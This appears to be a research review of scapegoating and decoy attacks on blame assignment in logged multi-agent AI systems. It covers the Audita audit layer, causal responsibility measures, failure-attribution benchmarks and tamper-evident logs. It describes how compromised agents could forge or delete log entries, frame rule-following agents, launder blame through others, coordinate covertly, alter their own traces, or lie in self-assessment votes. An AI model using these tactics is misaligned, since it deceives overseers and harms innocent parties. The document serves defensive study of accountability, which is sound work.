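# Scapegoating and decoy attacks on blame assignment in logged multi-agent systems

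## What is blame assignment in a logged multi-agent system, and how could it be attacked?

Blame assignment means working out who caused a failure and who was at fault for it. In a multi-agent system there may be many candidates. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines such a system as a network of two or more autonomous AI agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through messages or a shared environment. Machines and people often act alongside them. A logged system stores the messages that pass between these parties, and investigators compute their finding from those messages.

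An attacker can manipulate a finding of blame. In a *scapegoating attack*, the attacker arranges events or records so that a harmless party receives the blame. A *decoy* is unusual conduct that an attacker adds to confuse the analysis or to reduce its own share of the blame.

### An incident in a warehouse

In a hypothetical warehouse, software agents direct driverless vehicles. A routing agent sends a loaded vehicle through a corridor, and a speed agent, supplied by another company, sets its speed above the corridor's limit. A human supervisor receives sensor reports and can halt any vehicle. A worker steps into the corridor, the supervisor does not halt the vehicle, and it passes within half a metre of the worker.

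The incident is fictional, but its parts are based on the simulated facility that Du and Chen (2026) use for their tests in *Audita*. In that facility, an alarm condition becomes true as soon as a person and a robot are less than 0.5 metres apart. The operator declares which condition counts as the adverse outcome, so an inquiry can start without an injury, for example after a near miss or a ruined batch.

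Several parties want a finding, and Du and Chen point out that each has reason to blame the others. They do not spell out the motives, but these are easy to supply:

- The operator has to decide what to fix. If the fault lies with the speed agent, its supplier may have to pay, whereas a fault in the supervision is the operator's own.
- The insurer has to price the loss, and pays less if the fault lies with someone it does not cover.
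- The vendor of the speed agent wants to keep its product on the market, and would rather point to the route or to the missing halt.
- The regulator needs an account of the event. If it approved the site, a fault in one company's conduct is more comfortable than a fault in the rules.

These parties rarely work for the same organisation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

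The law is another reason to keep records. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to log events in high-risk systems. An amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), so Du and Chen's description of the logging duty as already in force is out of date.

Even honest investigators may disagree about what caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can support several plausible attributions, each with its own rationale, because a task can often be done in more than one valid way. The paper is not about attackers, but one can infer from it that an attacker may only need to promote a plausible attribution rather than invent a far-fetched one.

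### Audita

Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen, of Duke University, released *Audita* as a preprint in August 2026. It is the fullest formal treatment of these attacks, and it describes an audit layer that combines a record of messages that outsiders can verify with a causal calculation that uses only the verified messages. Du and Chen state theorems about how an attacker can and cannot affect the result. They tested the system on language models solving school mathematics problems together and on simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. They have not yet tested it on physical robots or production systems, so the results may not hold there.

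### Signed messages and citations

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. Auditability is the system property that makes this possible, and auditing is reconstructing what happened from trustworthy evidence. The paper argues that most deployed agent systems are not auditable enough. In one example, a log shows an agent calling an outside service but omits that a different agent had delegated the task, so an investigator would miss which agent initiated the call.

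Du and Chen's remedy starts with the form of the message. They use the word *principal* for any party that acts under its own signing key, whether an AI agent, a robot controller or a human supervisor. Each message from a principal has five parts:

- the author;
- the content, such as "set the speed to 2 metres per second";
- the citations, which identify the earlier messages the author was acting on;
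- the committed effect, meaning the change in the world that the author undertakes to bring about;
- a digital signature over the other four parts, which only the holder of the author's key can produce.

Each citation is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a message. In practice, nobody can construct a different message with the same fingerprint. Recipients sign receipts for the messages they receive. At fixed intervals, a recorder seals the latest messages under one combined hash and links it to the previous seal, so any later change to a sealed message can be detected.

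An auditor can then sort the evidence. Messages whose signatures, citations, receipts and seals all check out form the *certified record*. Messages that fail a check are suspect. A message is missing if a citation, receipt or seal refers to it but nobody can produce it.

Du and Chen call a citation "an admission". If the speed agent's command cites the routing agent's message, the speed agent has stated under its own signature that it acted because of that message. Ordinary logs rarely contain such statements. Nian and colleagues observe that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so the investigator has to infer the connections.

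Neither signatures nor citations establish that a message is true or well meant. A signature ties a command to a key, and an insider can sign a harmful command with a valid key. Although the speed agent makes the admission, its citation also places the routing agent on the path that leads to the harm, and one of Du and Chen's attacks exploits this.

### From "but for" to actual cause

A standard legal test for causation, the but-for test, counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose that the warehouse incident needed the route, the excess speed and the missing halt. If any one of them had been absent, the worker would not have been in danger, so each passes the test.

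The test fails when causes duplicate each other. Suppose two agents each send a command to speed up, and either command alone would make the vehicle go too fast. Removing just one command would not prevent the near miss, so neither passes the test, and the near miss appears to have no cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example to discuss a second difficulty. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if Suzy hadn't thrown, yet most people want to say that Suzy broke the bottle.

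His definition, now usually called the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, handles both problems. In plain words, a set of events X is an *actual cause* of an outcome when three conditions hold:

1. The events in X and the outcome all really happened.
2. If the events in X had gone differently, while certain other facts W stayed exactly as they were, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

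The modified definition lets the investigator freeze facts only "exactly as they were". Earlier versions also let the investigator imagine other events going differently, for instance that Billy never threw. In the actual case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the investigator freezes that fact and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws, and freezing other facts does not change that.

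Under the definition, the pair of duplicate speed commands is the cause. Each command is part of that cause, but neither is a cause by itself.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. The structural approach has some support from law. Legal scholars test for duplicate causes by asking whether an event was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the structural approach with that test, and Du and Chen prove that the two pick out the same causes in incidents where adding an event can never prevent the harm.

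Audita applies the definition in three steps. It first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order that a halt cancelled in time. It then searches the remaining events for the smallest sets that meet Halpern's conditions. Finally, in a step called *replay*, it re-runs the recorded incident with the chosen events changed and reports a cause only if the risk of harm drops by at least a declared margin.

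### Degree of responsibility

Knowing whether something was a cause doesn't tell us how responsible it was. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. Every winning vote was decisive in the close election, but no single vote was in the landslide, so each voter seems less responsible for that result. They measure a vote's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change before that vote becomes decisive. The degree is 1 at 6–5 and 1/6 at 11–0, where five other votes must change first.

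Du and Chen write the same idea in terms of the modified definition:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of events changed and |W| the number held fixed, for a minimal cause. In the 11–0 election, an investigator has to change six votes to alter the result and doesn't need to hold anything fixed, so the degree is again 1/6. For Suzy's throw, the investigator changes one event and holds one fact fixed, so the degree is 1/2.

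A principal's messages may appear in several minimal causes. The principal's grade is the highest value of ρ among those causes, so splitting one command into three messages does not lower it. A principal whose messages appear in no minimal cause gets a grade of 0.

Three versions of the warehouse incident show how the grades behave.

A single command from the speed agent is the sole cause of the danger, because the vehicle runs a fixed loop that no agent chose and nobody has a duty to halt it. To prevent the danger, one event has to change and nothing has to stay fixed, which gives 1/(1 + 0) = 1.

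Two agents each order the vehicle to speed up, and either order alone would have been enough. Both orders have to change before the worker is safe, so X has two members and each agent gets 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2.

The two commands are jointly necessary because the danger requires both the route and the excess speed. Changing either one alone averts it. Each command is therefore a separate minimal cause with one member, and each agent gets 1/(1 + 0) = 1.

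Unlike shares, these grades need not sum to 1. They sum to 2 for the two agents in the last case and to 11/6 for the eleven voters in the landslide. The grades of n duplicate commands do sum to 1, because each command gets 1/n, but Suzy's 1/2 and Billy's 0 sum to only 1/2.

The grades also can't serve as a simple ranking of blame. In one of Du and Chen's test cases, two planners each propose a harmful action, either proposal is sufficient, and a dispatcher passes both on in one command. Each planner gets a grade of 1/2, but the dispatcher gets 1 because nothing would have happened without its command. Audita marks a party that only relays what it received as a "conduit" so that readers don't mistake it for the originator.

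There is some evidence that the measure captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility (Chockler, 2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*). *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) applies it to groups of agents whose joint plan has failed, a setting similar to the warehouse, and shows that computing the degrees takes polynomial time for many such plans.

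### Involvement is not culpability

A positive degree of responsibility means only that an agent was involved. The routing agent can score 1 even if it chose an open corridor, as its instructions required. Chockler and Halpern warn that their notions deliberately ignore an agent's intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter for moral judgement.

Du and Chen also define a *duty* as a rule registered for a principal, and a *breach* as conduct that violates it. They find a principal *culpable* only when involvement and breach are both present. A missing action can count as either involvement or breach. For example, if the supervisor had a duty to halt the vehicle and did not, Audita treats the absent halt as an event that could have gone differently.

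The table applies this to the original incident. The last row adds a maintenance agent that skipped a required review before sending a command that never took effect.

| Principal | Conduct | Degree of responsibility | Breach | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing agent | Sent the vehicle through an open corridor | 1 | None | Involved, not culpable |
| Speed agent | Set a speed above the limit | 1 | Speed limit | Culpable |
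| Supervisor | Sent no halt | 1 | Duty to halt | Culpable |
| Maintenance agent | Skipped a required review | 0 | Duty to review | In breach, not involved |

A format that names a single culprit could not represent this result. It would include either the speed agent or the supervisor, but not both, and could not show that the maintenance agent broke a rule but did not contribute to the danger.

The formal definition is looser than the description suggests. In their general account, Du and Chen say that the inquiry into causation is about whether the *violation* made a difference to the outcome. But the definition requires only that the principal has some breach and some positive degree of responsibility, and it doesn't require the two to be connected. Suppose the routing agent also failed to file a required status report during the incident. It would be in breach because of the missing report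 and involved because of its lawful route. The definition would then make it culpable for the near miss, even though the missing report contributed nothing to it. This case is an inference from Du and Chen's wording, and they do not discuss it.

"Blame" also has a technical sense in the older literature. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew. In their example, one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. In Audita, culpability depends on registered duties, and a principal's beliefs matter only to the extent that a duty refers to the messages the principal had received.

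### Three places to attack

The most direct attack is to change the log after the event. The speed agent's vendor might insert a message in which the routing agent appears to order the high speed, or the supervisor might delete the sensor report that warned of a person in the corridor. The difficulty depends on how the log is protected. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection: none, append-only, linked by hashes, and signed. With no protection, anyone with write access can alter an entry without detection. Signatures and seals are meant to make a forged entry fail verification and a deleted one leave a visible gap.

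**Conduct during the incident.** An attacker can also leave the log alone and behave so that an accurate log points to another agent. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious agents that "launder attribution" by not always delivering the wrong answer themselves. In one attack, the malicious agent delegates to a benign agent the task of returning an incorrect answer to the user. Someone who checks only which agent gave the answer will identify the benign one.

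Du and Chen go further by constructing cases where a rule-following party is *pivotal*, meaning that the harm would not have happened if that party alone had acted differently. In the warehouse, a compromised speed agent might behave well until it sees a message from the routing agent, then order the dangerous speed. Every signature is valid, and the worker would indeed have been safe without the routing message.

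An observer who sees every message may still miss such behaviour. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can hide coordination in exchanges that such an observer cannot tell apart from harmless ones.

An auditor who suspects a frame-up has to find out who arranged it. Du and Chen compare each principal's conduct with a *reference standard*, a policy declared for that principal. They call each difference a *deviation* and replay the incident with the deviations removed. A deviation may be harmless and may break no rule. For example, a supervisor who halts a vehicle for good reason deviates from the planned schedule. An attacker can also target this analysis. It can make the supervisor's sensible halt look like the act that set up the routing agent, or add decoys in the hope that its own deviation will be hard to find among them or will receive a lower grade.

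The result also depends on the choice of model. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start. In a simple model, both are parts of the cause. He then adds a variable for whether the fire started through the match alone, and lets the fire depend on that variable and on the lightning. Now only the lightning is a cause, and the match is not even part of one. Halpern regards this as a merit, since the model should reflect what the investigator cares about. In a dispute over liability, it looks more like a weakness that someone could exploit. Applying the same step to the two duplicate speed commands, which Halpern does not do, would leave one agent at 1/2 and move the other from 1/2 to 0, without any change to the log or to what happened in the corridor.

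Audita narrows this freedom by fixing the variables mechanically, with one for each certified message that passes the first screening and one for each required message that nobody sent. Someone still has to choose the duties and the reference standards, and whoever chooses them may benefit from the finding.

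## How easily are current methods for finding the culprit misled?

*Failure attribution* is the task of finding which agent, and which step, made a multi-agent run fail. Researchers developed tools for this mainly to help with debugging, and most of the tools work from an ordinary log, without signatures or registered duties. They often name the wrong agent even when nobody is trying to mislead them, and several features of their design would help an attacker.

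### A language model as the judge

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that much of the later work builds on. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, whose agents were trying to answer real-world questions with tools such as a web browser. Three experts labelled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step. The labelling took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

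A step is decisive if correcting it and letting the later steps adjust would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one gets the label.

Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, usually GPT-4o, to find the same agent and step. They tried three formats:

- all-at-once, where the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step;
- step-by-step, where the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake;
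- binary search, where the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step remains.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent, from all-at-once reading, and 14.2% for identifying the step, from step-by-step reading. Both figures are averages that include trials in which the model had the correct final answer to the question. Without that answer, step-by-step reading found the right agent in 26% of the logs from automatically generated systems, compared with 29% for random guessing.

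Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three formats came close to 0% for the step.

These errors may be tolerable in debugging. Over many runs of the same system, all three formats correctly identified the agent that failed most often, so a developer would still know where to start. A dispute over one accident involves only one run, so the errors can't be averaged out.

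### Better scores in 2026

Two papers from 2026 report much higher accuracy on Who&When, although their set-ups differ from the original and from each other.

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLocate, a method in which a judge model proposes which agent and step to blame. Three evaluators then read the log and the judge's answer and vote, with each vote weighted by the evaluator's stated confidence. The evaluators normally run on the same underlying model as the judge and differ only in their prompts. Xia and colleagues then fine-tune the judge on the results. Their best version found the correct agent in 69.05% of the automatically generated logs and the correct step in 38.10%.

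The judge was fine-tuned on other logs from the same benchmark, so its training cases were similar to the test cases. The test set also seems small. All the percentages in the main comparison are multiples of 1/42, which suggests 42 test logs. If so, a single log changes the score by 2.4 points.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) presents a training-free method that estimates which earlier messages each step relied on and builds a graph of these connections. It then checks whether the agent that received a message used it faithfully, which helps distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. A model makes the final choice using the whole log and these findings.

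The table compares results on the automatically generated logs when the methods do not have the correct answer.

| Method | Model | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Step-by-step (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| AgentLocate (Xia and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 69.1% | 38.1% |
| All-at-once (Guo and colleagues) | Jev | 64.3% | 50.0% |
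| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | Jev | 66.7% | 54.0% |

Much of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from the choice of model and the form of the question. Jev is a decision model that returns probabilities over fixed options instead of free text. When it replaced GPT-4o, the accuracy of plain all-at-once reading in identifying the step rose from 13.5% to 50.0%, and BLADE's extra analysis added four points. Guo and colleagues adapted the seven rival methods to run on Jev, so their results do not show how the original systems would perform.

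The logs from the benchmark's one hand-built system remain harder. BLADE found the agent in 58.6% of them and the step in 31.0%.

Scores are higher still where researchers inserted the failures on purpose. On one part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, BLADE found 80.9% of the decisive steps. In 636 of 811 runs, the original logs revealed the inserted step because it was the only event that did not match the coordinating agent's own ledger. Guo and colleagues removed such fields before testing, but the inserted errors still stood out more than natural ones. When BLADE flagged a decision as a misuse of its source, it was the decisive step in 59.5% of cases on these runs, but in only 11.9% on Who&When. The errors of an attacker who tries to blend in may look more like those in Who&When, so the 80.9% is a poor guide to how BLADE would perform against one.

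### Where the blame tends to land

An attacker can exploit a method that already errs in a predictable direction. Xia and colleagues found that models often blame agents that act late in a run, such as those that verify an answer or retrieve a document. Earlier mistakes first become visible at these agents' steps, so the model blames the agent where the error appears instead of the one that caused it. The same agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, which makes the bias harder to notice. In the warehouse, a compromised speed agent could use this bias by planting a false value early and leaving another agent to act on it.

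The rule that only the earliest decisive error counts has the opposite weakness. Suppose the routing agent makes an honest mistake at step 3, the speed agent deliberately adds another at step 10, and correcting either would have saved the run. Under the rule, only the routing agent gets the blame. An attacker could therefore avoid blame by waiting for another agent to make a decisive error first, or by provoking one. Zhang and colleagues chose the rule to settle which of several errors to label, and do not discuss how an attacker could exploit it.

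Current methods can also blame the wrong party when the culprit's fault was failing to act. Du and Chen tested 74 simulated incidents in which a machine strikes a worker during maintenance because nobody sent a required halt. Every logged command was within the rules. Language-model judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of candidates included the party that should have sent the halt.

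The same gap may exist in Who&When. Du and Chen report that 58.7% of its logs include an agent responsible for checking or coordinating that stayed silent through the decisive error and does not appear in the label. They inferred these responsibilities from the agents' role names, so some of the agents may not have had a duty to intervene. If the finding holds, an attacker that causes harm by withholding a message has a good chance of escaping notice.

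### Re-running the incident and sharing out the blame

In *single-site scoring*, the investigator deletes or corrects one step, reruns the rest and checks whether the failure disappears. This is a form of the but-for test, so two agents whose commands duplicate each other both score zero. Colluding agents could exploit this by each sending the harmful command.

Xia and colleagues point out that the conclusion can also vary from one re-run to the next, because changing one step often changes the prompts, tool results and coordination that follow.

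The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids the problem with duplicates. The investigator imagines adding the agents' actions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each action changes the outcome when it arrives:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [harm with i and everyone before it − harm with only those before it]

If two commands are duplicates, whichever comes first causes all the harm. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If both commands are needed, whichever comes second completes the harm, so each again has a Shapley value of 1/2. The Shapley values are therefore the same in both situations, but the degree of responsibility differs: it is 1/2 for each duplicate and 1 for each necessary command.

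Shapley values are also shares of a fixed total. If the speed agent makes a third party's action necessary as well, its share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, while its degree of responsibility stays at 1. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment.

Graph methods such as BLADE help trace an error to its source by mapping which messages depended on which, but the model infers these dependencies from the text of the log. Guo and colleagues describe them as "plausible relations rather than verified causal links". A misleading message could therefore distort the graph as well as the final judgement, although they did not test this.

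### Audita's comparison on live failures

Du and Chen compared Audita with several of these methods on a group of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner sets out the task, three solvers work on it, an aggregator combines their answers in a particular way that is its declared duty, and a verifier checks the result. Du and Chen generated three sets of 480 cases, with some faults inserted on purpose, and used replay to verify which agents were responsible.

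Their measure is *responsibility error*, the distance between the grades that a method reports and the true ones. A perfect result scores 0.

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge, all-at-once | 0.589 |
| Single-site scoring | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answer | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answer | 0.159 |

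Audita's error is roughly a third of the judge's. The version without the correct answer does slightly better than the version with it, because the latter counts a wrong sum as a breach even when the solver followed every rule. The true grades do not count such honest mistakes as breaches.

The comparison depends heavily on how Du and Chen define the true grades, which they derive from the registered duties as well as from causation. Audita receives those duties. Without them, its error is 0.408, the same as for single-site scoring. The result supports giving an investigator the rules, but it doesn't show how well a language-model judge would do if it had the same rules and could grade several agents.

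Audita's lead over the Shapley value is also modest, at about 0.05 to 0.06, and each method's results varied by 0.03 to 0.04 across the three sets. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Shapley value did better, scoring 0.041 to Audita's 0.111.

The judge's error is high because two agents were responsible in nearly every harmful run and the judge could name only one. A solver made a mistake, and the aggregator failed in a duty that would have stopped it. Du and Chen put the proportion of such runs at 95% to 98%, but their counts are 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41, and the second is only 91%. The proportion is also specific to this system, because it depends on the aggregator having that duty. Still, when two agents share the fault, an attacker avoids blame if the judge names the other agent.

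### Accidents with no culprit

Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. One part consists of 300 accidents caused by events in the environment. No agent contributed to these accidents, so the correct answer is that nobody is to blame.

Language-model judges named someone in every run, in all three formats, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A statistical anomaly detector also named a culprit every time, since some message is always the most unusual, but Audita named nobody.

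Audita succeeded here because of its design. No command's effect had reached the outcome, so its first screening left nobody to grade. The judges' failure is more informative because it suggests that such a tool, when asked "who did this?", will name someone whether or not there is a culprit, so a party that wants to blame a rival may need only to start an inquiry. However, Du and Chen's main judge model was Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, and a current model might choose "NONE" more often.

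On the five main types of incident in CulpaBench, Audita's average error was 0.000, compared with 0.303 to 0.343 for the judges, 0.433 for single-site scoring and 0.452 for the Shapley value. The true grades come from separate code that applies the same definition of responsibility as Audita, so the perfect score shows that Audita computes this definition correctly on these cases, but not whether the definition is right.

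### Reliance on the log

Two types of incident in CulpaBench produce identical transcripts. In the first, either of two commands is enough to cause the harm. In the second, a lock stops one of the commands from taking effect. A method that reads only the transcript must return the same verdict for both, so it is wrong about at least one. Audita told them apart in every case by checking whether each command had changed the state of the facility.

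This limit applies to any reader of a transcript, however capable. Someone who controls what goes into the log can mislead the analysis more directly. When Du and Chen added forged entries to an unsigned copy of their record, the analysis identified an innocent party as the culprit in all 450 trials.

Audita loses its advantage when it has only an ordinary log. The logs in the Who&When benchmark have no signatures and cannot be re-run, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita that looks for duties and structure in the text. They used the same model for every method.

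| Method | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, all-at-once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Judge, step-by-step | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Judge, binary search | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| Audita, reduced version | 40.8% | 32.1% |

Du and Chen describe the reduced version as comparable with the judges. That is fair for identifying the step, but the reduced version scores lowest of the four at identifying the agent, ten points behind the best. An operator who keeps ordinary logs should not expect to gain anything from Audita's causal analysis after an accident.

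The best format for finding the agent also changed. Step-by-step reading was the worst in the 2025 tests with GPT-4o but the best here. Two investigators with the same log could reach different findings by choosing different models or formats, and a party to a dispute could try several and present the finding it preferred.

### When the agents judge themselves

Another approach is to have the agents that took part assign blame. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, argue that an outside judge is unnecessary because each agent already has information about its own role and what it observed. In their protocol, a separate model lists every component that could have failed, including machines and people. Each agent reviews its own conduct, then votes privately for the component or components it considers responsible.

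The full protocol also lets agents read each other's reports and question each other before they vote, but this made the results worse. After reading the reports, agents tended to agree on a culprit, often the wrong one, and questioning did not correct these mistakes. Without these two steps, the protocol beat a single language-model judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50 percentage points.

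Some of the test cases resemble an attack. In a simulated trading firm, for example, one agent invents a corporate scandal and another reports made-up earnings in a well-formed analysis. A harder case for the protocol is an agent that causes the harm and then lies in the vote. The voting formula gives some idea of what would happen. The weight of an agent's vote is

w = 0.25 + ½ (1 − d/N)

where N is the number of components that could have failed, and d measures how far the vote differs from one in which the agent accuses only itself. An agent that accuses only itself has d = 0 and a weight of 0.75. An agent that accuses one other component has d = 2, which gives 0.75 − 1/N. With seven components, that is about 0.61.

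Suppose the warehouse has seven components and four voting agents, and the speed agent is at fault. The speed agent votes against the routing agent, and two honest agents vote against the speed agent, giving it a score of 1.21. The routing agent sees in the log that the speed agent acted on its message, wrongly concludes that it caused the danger, and votes against itself. Its score is 0.75 + 0.61 = 1.36, so the protocol names the routing agent. A plain count would have been a tie at two votes each.

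The formula gives extra weight to self-accusation because an agent has direct access to its own component. That makes sense if agents are honest and well informed, but it also means that an attacker gains more from getting the victim to accuse itself than from winning any other agent's vote.

This calculation is an illustration and does not come from Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. In it, a lone liar fails if a third honest agent votes against the speed agent, because that raises the speed agent's score to 1.82. Small groups are more exposed, and only two agents took part in 23 of the 121 Who&When cases that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used. With two agents, the scores are equal if the culprit and the victim accuse each other. If the victim sees nothing wrong and accuses nobody, the culprit's vote decides the result.

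Sharing reports would give a liar more influence, since a persuasive false report could start the kind of convergence that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues observed. Their stronger version of the protocol prevents this by keeping votes independent.

The protocol also requires the number of culprits as an input. In their tests, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues supplied the true number, which was one, two or five, and the tally picked out that many of the highest-scoring components. After a real accident, nobody knows this number in advance. If an investigator assumes there is one culprit when there was none, a single false accusation is enough for the protocol to name an innocent component.

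## Can forged or deleted log entries convict an innocent party?

Unreliable records can get innocent people convicted even when nobody tries to frame them. In the UK, the Post Office kept its branch accounts on a computer system called Horizon and held branch managers, known as subpostmasters, responsible for any shortfall it showed. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 because of faults in the software, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office Horizon Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes the ordeal as "disastrous" and reports that some people were held responsible for small sums, while others were wrongly sent to prison.

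A well-protected record does not help the accused if investigators rely on a different one. In his High Court ruling on a civil case that subpostmasters brought over Horizon, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) distinguishes between a sealed audit store, whose contents nobody should be able to change, and the "management data" that the Post Office usually consulted. In 2012, the management data showed that the subpostmaster at Lepton had reversed a payment of £76.09. He paid the sum but denied the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant, and the audit store then showed that he was right. Auditors had warned in 2011 that some users could, without documented approval, change the reports used as evidence. Fraser held that remote access to Horizon from outside the branch weakened the management data further. He could see no good reason for failing to consult the audit store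 in a serious dispute, although Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, charged for some requests.

### How a log can reveal tampering

Few agent systems secure their logs against tampering. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found in a 2026 preprint that AI agents can alter their own traces. In tests that Nian and colleagues report, checking each action before it ran and recording it in a tamper-evident log added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds, so speed does not seem to be the obstacle to wider use.

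A tamper-evident log does not prevent anyone from altering an entry, but it allows others to detect the change. The basic method is a hash chain, in which the hash for each entry depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

h(k) = H(h(k − 1), entry k)

If someone changes entry 15 in a hash chain, its hash, h(15), changes, and so does every later hash. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute all of these hashes. To detect the change, somebody else must hold a copy of an original later hash to compare.

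Audita meets this need by publishing its seals. The recorder computes each seal's combined hash by hashing every message in the batch, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the Merkle root, remains. Anyone can then check that a message belongs to a batch of 1,024 using only ten other hashes.

A recorder could still leave a message out before sealing the batch. Delivery receipts make this harder, because a signed receipt without a matching message reveals a gap. But the proofs by Du and Chen cover only deletions made after the seal. To protect messages before then, Du and Chen rely on short windows and on running several copies of the recorder.

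A dishonest recorder might also keep two versions of the log and show each to a different party. One remedy is for several parties to keep the same root. For sites with several stakeholders, Du and Chen propose that the operator, the vendors and the insurer all sign each seal. Two different roots for the same window would then be evidence that the recorder misbehaved. The records are small, at about 393 bytes for each signed message and 118 kilobytes for a complete incident.

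### PeerReview and the right to answer an accusation

Much of this design goes back to *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system for networks whose computers, or nodes, belong to organisations that may not trust each other. Each node keeps its own hash-chained log, so there is no central recorder. Whenever a node sends or acknowledges a message, it attaches a signed statement of its latest hash. A node cannot invent an entry for a message it never received, because the entry must include the sender's signed statement.

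Other nodes act as witnesses, collecting the signed statements and regularly requesting the log. Suppose a server has 10 units of storage to lend, promises 8 to one client and 5 to another, and keeps a separate log for each. Each log looks correct to the client who sees it. But the witnesses receive signed statements from both clients, and no single log can match them all, which proves that the server is at fault.

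The witnesses also check the node's behavior by feeding the logged inputs to a reference program, a trusted copy of the software that the node is supposed to run. If the program's outputs differ from the logged ones, the node has deviated.

PeerReview guarantees that no correct node ever exposes another correct node, and that no correct node remains under suspicion forever. Other nodes may suspect a node that is slow to acknowledge a message, but it can clear itself by responding. A node can check the evidence against another node without trusting the witness that supplied it. A faulty node is certain to be caught only if at least one of its witnesses is honest, but a correct node's defence does not depend on having an honest witness.

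The guarantee requires the software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Du and Chen point out that language-model agents are not deterministic and have no reference program. An agent may act differently on a second run without having done anything wrong. Audita therefore compares an agent's conduct with its registered duties.

PeerReview also cannot check whether a node's reports about the outside world are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The station can keep a perfect log of false readings, and a sensor in the warehouse could do the same.

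### Why a forged entry changes nothing

Only certified messages enter Audita's causal calculation as established facts. Suppose the vendor of the speed agent wants to insert a message in which the routing agent orders the dangerous speed. The vendor cannot produce a valid signature because it does not have the routing agent's key. Copying a signature from a genuine message would also fail, because that signature covers different content. The vendor also cannot add the message to an old batch without changing a root that other parties already hold.

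The forged message is therefore set aside as suspect. The genuine messages still pass their checks, which don't depend on the forgery, so the calculation has the same inputs as before and returns the same grades.

This argument assumes that nobody has stolen the routing agent's key. It also does not cover an attacker that frames the victim by how it acts and leaves the record truthful.

The forgeries by Du and Chen framed the victim in all 450 trials on the unsigned copy of the record, and the responsibility error rose to as much as 0.365. On the certified record, the same forgeries framed nobody and the error stayed at 0.000. The result confirms that the software rejects invalid messages as designed, but it does not show how much protection comes from the signatures and how much from the seals, because the unsigned copy lacked both.

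### What a deletion does to the grades

Cryptography cannot stop the holder of a file from destroying it. After a deletion, the seal still shows that a message existed, but the auditor may no longer know what it contained. Audita therefore reports a range of responsibility instead of a single grade.

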